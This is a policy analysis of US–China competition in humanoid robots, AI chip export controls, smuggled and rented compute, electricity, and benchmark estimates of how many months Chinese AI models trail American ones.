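A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 powered joints, not counting the fingers, and an actuator moves each one. Each actuator combines an electric motor, a reducer, a position sensor and some electronics. The reducer is a compact gearbox that lowers the motor's speed and increases its turning force. With a 100-to-1 reducer, a motor running at 3,000 revolutions a minute turns the joint at 30 revolutions a minute with 100 times the force, ignoring friction. The gears have to fit almost perfectly, because a little play at the shoulder causes a large error at the hand.

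Japanese companies such as Harmonic Drive Systems have long led in the most precise reducers, though Chinese makers now sell cheaper ones. China leads in small, powerful motors and the rare-earth magnets inside them, in batteries, and in many of the cameras and laser scanners that robots share with electric cars. Japanese, European and American companies remain strong in force sensors. Unitree makes its own motors, reducers and sensors, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026), which helps to explain its low prices. The United States leads in processors, and many humanoids, including Chinese ones, use Nvidia computers with chips made in Taiwan.

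The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for one of Tesla's Optimus robots would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. The estimate came from outside Tesla and covered one design, and non-Chinese parts would become cheaper if their makers had more orders. But a company that had to pay almost three times as much for parts could hardly compete with Unitree on price. Tesla's robot team was still inspecting factories around Shanghai in September 2026, and several of them had already won orders, according to a headline citing supply-chain sources that was listed beside 第一财经's *特朗普下令美国贸易代表就机器人和机械进口寻求谈判* (2026).

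American companies would find it hard to replace these suppliers quickly. Bob Little, a former head of robotics strategy at the component maker Novanta, worries most about sensors, actuators and precision gears, according to 商傳媒's *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安 川普暫不課關稅尋求協商* (2026). The machines that make such parts are often imported too. *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (Sun, 2026) reports that the United States imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion worth of machine tools it bought in 2025, and that no American volume producer could be confirmed for the grinders that finish small gears. So an American reducer factory would probably have to start by importing its equipment.

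### How robots learn to use their hands

The main type of robot-control model is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. It takes in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and produces the next short burst of movement. It repeats this many times a minute, each time with new images. Developers usually start with a model already trained on text and pictures from the internet, which can recognize a cup, and then train it to pick one up.

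The most direct way to collect training data for a robot is teleoperation. A person moves the robot's arms by remote control, often with a headset and hand-held controllers, while a computer records the images and every joint movement. A model trained on many of these recordings learns to predict what the operator would do next. The data are good because they show the right movements on the right machine, but recording an hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's work. In 2024, Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco startup, trained its first general control model, π0, on roughly 10,000 hours of robot data. One operator working full-time would have needed about five years to record that much.

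Training robots in simulation is much cheaper than training them in the real world. Thousands of virtual robots practise at once, and the software rewards those that succeed. Engineers randomly vary the friction, weights and lighting so that the model can handle differences between the simulation and the real world. Simulation works well for teaching robots to walk, which is why humanoids can now run and do somersaults. It works less well for hands, because simulators are poor at modelling cloth, cables and anything else that bends or slips.

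Video of people at work is the most plentiful source of training data. It shows a whole task but not how hard the person gripped, and a human hand differs from a robot's. Developers are also adding "world models", which predict what the robot's surroundings will look like after a movement. Counterpoint expects these to help robots with long tasks and unfamiliar conditions.

Data are the bottleneck because nobody has recorded everyday manual work in a form that robots can use, whereas language models learned from text that people had already published for other reasons. Robots also need a lot of practice to become reliable, since small failures add up. If a robot completes each step of a task with probability p, it completes n steps in a row with probability pⁿ, assuming that the failures are independent and that it can't correct them. At 99% per step, it finishes a 20-step task 82% of the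 time but a 100-step task only 37% of the time, which is too unreliable for a production line, though acceptable in a show.

American companies supply much of the technology that other robot makers build on. Google and Physical Intelligence have produced some of the best-known control models, and Nvidia sells simulators and chips. The American lead is hard to measure because control models have no widely accepted tests like those for chatbots, and results from one robot often don't carry over to another. Chinese companies can use some models from Physical Intelligence and Nvidia, which have released them with open weights, while AgiBot and Galbot, both Chinese, train their own. China may have the advantage in data, since it has far more humanoids in use and can hire operators for less. Leju's robots already work in several centres dedicated to recording training data.

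A control model has to react quickly on the robot's own computer, so it is usually small, and a limit on the largest training runs would not affect it. A pause on frontier models would mainly deprive robots of better general-purpose models for planning and understanding instructions.

### Real demand or a bubble

In November 2025 China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of a bubble in humanoid robots. It counted more than 150 makers, many with very similar products. Yet the government's five-year plan for 2026–2030 directs AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main driver of growth, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Thousands of regional and industry plans must follow the national plan, so local governments have the same reason to back local robot makers as they had to back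 local carmakers.

The state is also a large customer. According to Puresource News, Chinese robot makers reported orders worth over 2 billion yuan in 2025 from government agencies and businesses, mostly state-owned ones. The orders were for power plants, data centres and entertainment venues. Industry analysts it quoted thought demand was still below what the factories could make. Sales of robots to produce training data are another weakness, because those buyers are investing in future robots and will stop if the robots don't improve.

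Unitree earned more than 278 million yuan in profit on revenue of 1.7 billion yuan in 2025, and has since listed its shares in Shanghai. Universities and entertainers evidently want its robots. Most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026 came from robots that serve the public in parks, shops and other venues, which suggests that demand is spreading, though some of it may fade as the novelty wears off.

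There is a market for humanoids as research equipment and attractions, but not yet much of one for them as workers. The best evidence of demand for humanoid workers would be repeat orders from private manufacturers that had compared a humanoid's cost with that of a person or an ordinary robot arm. For investors, the history of electric cars is only partly reassuring. Rebates kept carmakers in business while their products improved, but even a poor electric car could take its owner to work, whereas a humanoid that drops one part in a hundred is of little use on an assembly line, however low its price.

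If the software improves, China will be ready to make the robots in large numbers. Smart Analytics forecasts half a million shipments a year by 2030, and Omdia forecasts more than a million by the early 2030s. Even if a bubble bursts in the meantime, it could leave behind experienced suppliers and a few strong companies, as the shake-out among Chinese carmakers is doing.

### What Washington has done

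The United States began restricting foreign mobile robots before many had arrived. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices before anyone can sell them in the country, stopped approving new models of foreign-made humanoids, robot dogs and other mobile robots. The national security agencies behind the decision feared that foreign governments could "remotely commandeer" the robots or use them to spy on Americans, according to the FCC's fact sheet (2026). They also feared dependence on foreign suppliers.

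The rule has large gaps. Importers can still sell any model that the FCC approved earlier, and the Pentagon can exempt new ones. Industrial arms, stationary robots and robots under 4.4 pounds (2 kg) are also exempt, according to Humanoid Guide's *FCC humanoid robot ban blocks future foreign made models*. The rule applies to robots from every foreign country, though lawyers widely understand China to be the target, as Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* explains. The rule doesn't restrict federal purchases. A defence bill that the House of Representatives passed in July would stop the Pentagon from buying Chinese humanoids, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

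Imports of factory robots are a harder problem because American manufacturers need them. In September 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating whether imported robots and industrial machinery threatened national security, according to White & Case's *Trump administration initiates Section 232 investigation on robotics and industrial machinery*. The department concluded that they did, because the United States makes too little of this equipment itself. Yet on 28 October 2026 Trump ordered trade talks instead of tariffs and gave officials 180 days to report on progress, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Directs Trade Talks on Robotics Imports, Leaves Tariffs Open* (2026). He may still impose tariffs afterwards or offer incentives for US production.

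A tariff on finished robots would protect American robot makers but raise costs for factories that buy from abroad. A tariff on parts would hurt the robot makers too, at least until suppliers in America or allied countries could sell actuators and gears at a similar price. Incentives for those suppliers would address the shortage more directly, but they would take years to work. The United States still has no national robotics strategy comparable to China's.

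## Chips, electricity and US export controls

China makes most of the world's batteries and ships nearly all humanoid robots, but it can't make enough AI chips. American companies design the best ones, and since 2022 the US government has tried to keep them out of China. The shortage matters to the case against a pause because Chinese companies would need enough compute to train much bigger models while American companies paused.

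Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and analysts usually measure compute in units of its H100, which first shipped in 2022. They divide a chip's peak calculations per second by the H100's, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this method, which leaves out memory and software and so overstates the performance of chips that are weak in either.

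### Making an AI chip

Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints them on silicon wafers. A lithography machine projects light through a patterned mask onto the wafer, and chemicals etch the pattern into the surface. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers, then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. Finer patterns fit more transistors onto each die, so it can do more calculations with the same electricity.

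Printing the finest patterns on chips requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that China can't legally buy them. According to the American Action Forum, the Netherlands and Japan have worked with the United States since 2022 to restrict other chipmaking machines too. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has to use older machines and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and riskier. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million.

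Defects make large dies expensive. If a process leaves an average of D randomly scattered defects per square centimetre, the share of dies of area A with no defects is e^(−DA). With an illustrative D of 0.2, 26% of 6.65-square-centimetre dies would have no defects, compared with 45% of 4-square-centimetre dies. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, shrank its dies by about this difference in area between its 2025 and 2026 models, probably because it now relies more on SMIC.

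To keep fast processor dies from waiting for data, AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made by stacking memory dies. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. In the last main step, packaging, a factory mounts the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a base with thousands of tiny wires. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large processor dies to eight memory stacks, and one bad connection can ruin the whole package.

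EUV machines, advanced fabrication and HBM are chokepoints because a few companies in the United States, Taiwan and allied countries control them. Packaging is less of a chokepoint for now, and Huawei plans to get most of its improvement over the next two years by putting more silicon in each package.

### What each control closed and left open

In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, a model from 2020. The limit depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia slowed those links and sold the modified chips as the A800 and H800. Allen told a US House committee that Nvidia's total sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year when these chips were legal.

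The October 2023 rule banned both chips by limiting processing power regardless of the speed of the links between chips. According to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the US government also blacklisted 13 Chinese companies that develop AI chips, including subsidiaries, so that foreign factories would need a licence to supply them. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has modest processing power but plenty of fast memory, and is better suited to running models than training them. Epoch AI found that about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, five times Huawei's reported output. By 2025, three Chinese firms had ordered another 1.3 million H20s for over $16 billion, according to IFP.

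TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2023 and 2024 in breach of US export controls, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. The dies also needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the United States restricted in December 2024. But Chinese firms had already stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects them to use up the stockpile in 2026.

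American policy then changed direction several times. In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. Trump's officials banned the H20 in April 2025 and later allowed it again. On 8 December 2025 they announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued in January 2026 by the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), made the change formal. Officials would now judge H200 applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Sellers had to certify that American customers had enough chips and send the H200s to an independent American laboratory for testing, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.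 A 25% tariff and a cap on volume also applied, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

McGuire had warned that three million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could make itself before 2028 or 2029. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimated that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November. China's government was a large part of the reason. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported that the government urged companies to buy domestic chips and withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China.

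### The rules in force in December 2026

Exporters still need a licence to sell H200-class chips to China, and US officials still refuse licences for more powerful chips by default. Exporters also need a licence to sell to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever those companies are. That requirement dates from November 2023, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters in May 2026 that it still applied, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

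Until 19 November 2026, though, a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips from a data centre abroad. A rule that took effect that day is meant to stop this. Anyone who ships or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to Chinese-headquartered companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of calculations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit calculations per second, which gives it a score of about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between linked sites.

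The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. It also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made at foreign factories and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The government is accepting comments until 19 January, so it may still amend the rule.

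The rule divided the administration. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that McGuire, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted to the end. If the rule was forced on the department, it might not last long, especially while the two presidents are trying to keep a trade truce. The House has passed a bill on rented compute by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate has not passed it.

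### How much more compute the United States has

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Nvidia would therefore produce about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei, because it would make about four times as many chips and each would be nearly seven times as powerful on average.

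Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures match the higher of McGuire's two scenarios, in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. McGuire described this scenario as very aggressive, but Anthropic doesn't mention that it was deliberately generous to Huawei.

| Estimate of Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | 2026 | Later |
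|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high scenario | 4% | 2% in 2027 |
| McGuire, middle scenario | under 3% | 1% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, memory from all sources | under 4% | no estimate |
| Epoch AI, Chinese-made HBM only | about 0.5% | about 1% in 2028 |

Epoch AI's two estimates differ because of memory. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Half use slower memory, and the rest depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. Other estimates are lower. Feith cited IFP's figure of 1–2% in testimony to Congress. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei below 1%, but it counts only Huawei's newest chips and compares them with the output of all its American competitors.

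Chhabra overstated the US lead in the number of AI chips when he told the Senate that US-designed chips probably outnumbered Chinese ones by "two orders of magnitude", or about a hundred to one. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in their home market in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*, while Nvidia sold about 4.5 million worldwide. Google and Amazon also make their own AI chips, but nowhere near enough to bring the ratio to a hundred to one.

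The gap between the two countries is smaller than the gap between the two companies, because China also uses many Nvidia chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the American advantage in total compute at about tenfold. Anthropic's paper puts it at roughly elevenfold if the United States tightens its controls, citing "one study" whose method it doesn't describe. The small difference between these figures may not show the effect of tighter controls, because the two may not be comparable. RAND refers to each country's capacity, while Anthropic refers to the compute each can access, which would include rented chips. American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022, according to Epoch AI data cited in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* Some of those chips are in other countries, and some have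 Chinese users.

A pause on training wouldn't by itself reduce the American lead in compute. Nvidia would keep making chips and American companies could keep installing them, so the lead would probably be bigger after a six-month pause. The United States would lose that benefit if American companies, unable to use the chips for training, bought fewer of them and Nvidia got permission to sell the rest to China.

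### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) had earlier estimated around 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

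Trade statistics support the higher numbers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports a far larger mismatch for servers made in Taiwan. Part of that mismatch is innocent, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, and many of the servers contain no restricted chips. But some shipments through South-East Asia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a server, a price that only AI servers reach. Nanos and colleagues think restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China.

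In a typical smuggling case, a little-known company outside China orders far more servers than its business could use, then sends them to China. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over shipments worth about $2.5 billion. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted to China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was happening, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

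Chinese companies can also rent chips in overseas data centres, which involves no smuggling. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly train their best models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. An analyst at Hutong Research told Kok and colleagues that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese firms. Before the November rule, IFP expected these centres to provide the equivalent of a million H100s at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. Nobody has a firm count, because cloud companies don't publish one, and rough bounds run from 670,000 to 9 million. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI compute.

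The most prominent company in this trade is Singapore-based Megaspeed, which bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Alibaba and others. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it couldn't find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

Within days, the November rule led at least two of Nvidia's server partners to suspend deliveries to South-East Asia and bankers to stop work on a $480 million loan for chips that ByteDance was going to use in Malaysia. If the rule holds, it will probably remove more Chinese compute than any control since 2022, though some of the demand will move to smugglers. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

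### Electricity

China has the advantage in electricity. It generated roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than twice the American total of about 4,400. It also added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity that year, over ten times what the United States added, according to Chhabra. He put China's reserve margin, the capacity beyond what it needs at peak demand, at 80–100%, compared with about 15% on American regional grids.

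These figures overstate the power available for data centres. Most of the new Chinese capacity is solar and wind, which produce at full power only part of the time. If it averages a fifth of its maximum output, 400 gigawatts of new capacity is equivalent to about 80 gigawatts of constant supply, and factories, homes and electric cars need much of that.

China still has far more power than its chips can use. If each Huawei chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including networking and cooling, the 1.5 million chips made in 2026 need a little over 2 gigawatts. To match Nvidia's output for the year, Huawei would have to make about 39 million of its current chips, which would need nearly 60 gigawatts. Electricity would seriously limit China only around that point, after its chip supply had grown about twenty-five-fold.

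The United States will reach the limit much sooner. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, most of which go to American companies, need about 2 kilowatts each, or some 12 gigawatts in total. The country added less than 40 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, again much of it solar. New chips could sit unused until power plants and grid connections are ready, though companies can build some data centres in other countries and each generation of chips does more with the same electricity. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin design delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell.

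Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s in 2030, on an optimistic forecast for Chinese memory production. That is at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. A power shortage would have to leave American companies unable to run most of their new chips before China's cheap electricity made up for the difference.

### Whether the controls slow China or speed its self-sufficiency

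Huang argued for years that American companies should compete in China because their presence there held back Chinese rivals. The market figures seem to support his argument. Nvidia says it had 95% of the Chinese market for AI chips before the controls, and its share was down to 55% in 2025. In 2026 Huang put it at zero, while Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion, Tom's Hardware reported. The research firm Bernstein predicts that Chinese chipmakers will be able to more than meet domestic demand by 2028, according to Forkast.

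But market share is a poor measure of self-sufficiency. When Nvidia leaves, Huawei's share rises even if Huawei doesn't make any more chips. Bernstein's forecast is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will still make only about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028 if it relies on Chinese HBM. Both could be right only if Chinese companies wanted far less compute than American ones, or had learned to manage with less.

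Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, replies that China was pursuing self-sufficiency long before 2022, through Made in China 2025 and a state fund for chipmakers. It argues that Chinese AI companies mainly lack compute and have stayed close to the frontier only by getting round the controls and by distillation. Anthropic thinks that closing these routes could secure an American lead of 12–24 months. Both Nvidia and Anthropic have money at stake. Nvidia wants to regain the Chinese market, while Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and would face more rival bidders for chips if Nvidia could sell freely to China.

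Chinese executives mostly agree that the chip shortage hurts. DeepSeek's chief executive has said money was never his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". After the November rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors the next generation of its model might take longer and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its data-centre plans. People who want to buy chips have a reason to stress the shortage, but executives don't normally volunteer bad news on an earnings call. Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs, especially startups, were also short of capital, so unlimited access to Nvidia chips wouldn't let them spend as American companies do.

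China's chip factories are improving at very different speeds. Memory production is growing fastest. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and should reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts Chinese HBM one generation behind the best, while Epoch AI says two. SMIC is working at 98% of capacity, and DeepSeek faces a wait of more than a year for the latest domestic chips. Lithography is improving most slowly. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030, and thinks SMIC's chips will stay at about today's density until then.

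Huawei has ways to make up some of the difference. It links thousands of chips into one system, although data then has to travel further and is often delayed by congestion. It also plans to stack processor dies, but not in its AI chips until 2030, about two years after Nvidia. For running models, as opposed to training them, memory speed often matters more than calculation speed, and Huawei may already match Nvidia on memory speed per dollar. Its chip moves about 4 terabytes a second and probably costs $20,000, while an Nvidia chip moves 8 and costs $40,000. Software is a bigger handicap. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with Huawei engineers on site, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia. The export controls may eventually remove this weakness, because Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's software will find its faults and help to fix them.

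The controls therefore both slow China and push it towards self-sufficiency, but so far the slowing is much the larger effect. Chinese companies can't get millions of Nvidia chips they would buy, while Huawei gains customers it can't fully supply. Beijing's treatment of the H200 also weakens Nvidia's case. The chip was better than anything made in China, but the government kept most of the shipments out to protect its own industry. It would hardly have let China become dependent on Nvidia even if Washington had allowed unlimited sales.

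The balance could change after 2030 if Chinese lithography succeeds. Anyone who expects the most important advances in AI before then has good reason to favour the controls. If AI matters mainly over several decades, the controls may give the United States a few years' advantage but leave China with a stronger chip industry.

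## How far Chinese AI models are behind, and how they keep up

Chinese companies have about a tenth of the compute that American ones do, yet their best models are only months behind. On Epoch AI's broad index of AI ability, the lag has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. Every model that has topped the index in that time came from the United States. Other estimates from 2026 vary from about six weeks to eight months because testers measure different abilities and count from different dates.

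### Counting the months

Analysts measure the lag by taking a Chinese model's score on a test, finding the first American model that reached it, and counting the months between the two release dates. In April 2026, for example, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's new V4 Pro. The model did about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

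Chinese and US models seldom have exactly the same score. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and its score on Epoch's index fell between those of GPT-5.3-Codex, from early February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from early March. The blogger scaling01 (2026) therefore put the lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Trend lines through each country's best models gave a lag of 6.1 months. The range depends on the release dates of two models, while a trend line can fail to show a recent change of pace.

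These figures measure how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now. The time China will need to reach the present American level may be much longer if American models have just jumped ahead. Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model of spring 2026, in March 2027, according to scaling01's trend lines. That is eleven months after Anthropic gave the model to selected partners, with a plausible range of about nine to fourteen months. This is only a forecast, but it is more relevant to the question of how long the United States would have a dangerous capability to itself.

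The size of the lag also depends on whether unreleased models count. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, its partners got the model on 7 April, and the public got a model of nearly the same ability, Claude Fable 5, in June. If a Chinese company matched Mythos Preview in March 2027, the lag would be twelve months counting from staff access, eleven from partner access or nine from the public release. The earliest date is the right one if the worry is that a company will use its model privately to speed up research. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but they generally do less safety testing before a release, so counting unreleased models on both sides would probably lengthen the lag.

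### Why the tests disagree

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Since any one benchmark covers few abilities, CAISI and Epoch combine many of them with a method from school examinations, item response theory. In CAISI's version, the probability that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties that best fit all the results at once. It then puts the abilities on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

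The gap varied by subject. Both V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 96% on one set of mathematics competition problems, and on graduate-level science questions V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 96%. But when CAISI asked the models to rewrite whole programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. On abstract visual puzzles, the scores were 46% and 79%. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro had looked equal to American models only two months older. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and kept some of the questions private, so no company could have trained on them. This makes its overall estimate of eight months more believable, though CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the answer, and it gave five subjects equal weight, which is somewhat arbitrary.

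The smallest estimates are based on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models for business customers. On this index, scaling01 put Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the index at the time, and scaling01 regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. In a test of office work, where models had to turn large piles of files into spreadsheets and presentations, Kimi K3 came second to Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026).

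The gap looks smaller still on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In the week of 16–22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, while Kimi K3, the best Chinese model, was 22nd with 1,488, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). At those scores, voters would prefer Gemini's answer to Kimi's about 56% of the time. Voters can judge style and tone more easily than whether a long calculation is right, so Arena probably understates the gap on the hardest tasks.

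News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in the spring, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3% in October. Readers can learn very little from these percentages. The 39-point gap on Arena is also 2.6% of Gemini's score, but 20 other models fall within it. To convert a percentage into a lead in time, readers would need to know how long the leaders took to gain the last few points.

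### The best models of late 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. It scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, the fourth-highest score in the world, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But on 8 December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol had 57. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, had 47, and Z.ai's GLM-5.4 had 42. In January the best Chinese model had been only four points behind.

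Part of this reversal comes from a change in how the index is scored. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 55 points in October, so it could not have ranked below MiniMax-M4's 47 in December unless Artificial Analysis had changed the scoring. The new version gives 60% of the weight to unpublished questions and 55% to complex agent tasks, both of which tend to lower Chinese scores. New American models also explain part of the reversal. By Huxiu's figures, the best American score rose by seven points in little more than a month, while the best Chinese score rose by one.

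When American companies release several better models in quick succession, the gap in points widens immediately, but the gap in months grows only as time passes without a Chinese model catching up. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, had trailed by eight points on its index during 2026, but by only four months. The frontier usually advances 14 points a year, so gaining eight points would normally take about seven months. The leading models had probably gained their latest points unusually fast.

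The lag in hacking ability, measured in months, has also held steady. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models by having them attack simulated computer networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten during most of 2025. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on three new, better defended networks as Claude Mythos 5, which represented the June frontier. That again puts the lag at about four months.

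The table sets these estimates side by side. The entry for GLM-5.2's overall ability comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Who measured, and what | Chinese model | American match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, its own choice of tests | V4 Pro, April 2026 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | V4 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |
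| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | between two neighbouring models | 1.2–1.6 months |
| scaling01, Epoch index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 months |
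| UK AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Mythos 5, June 2026 | 4 months |

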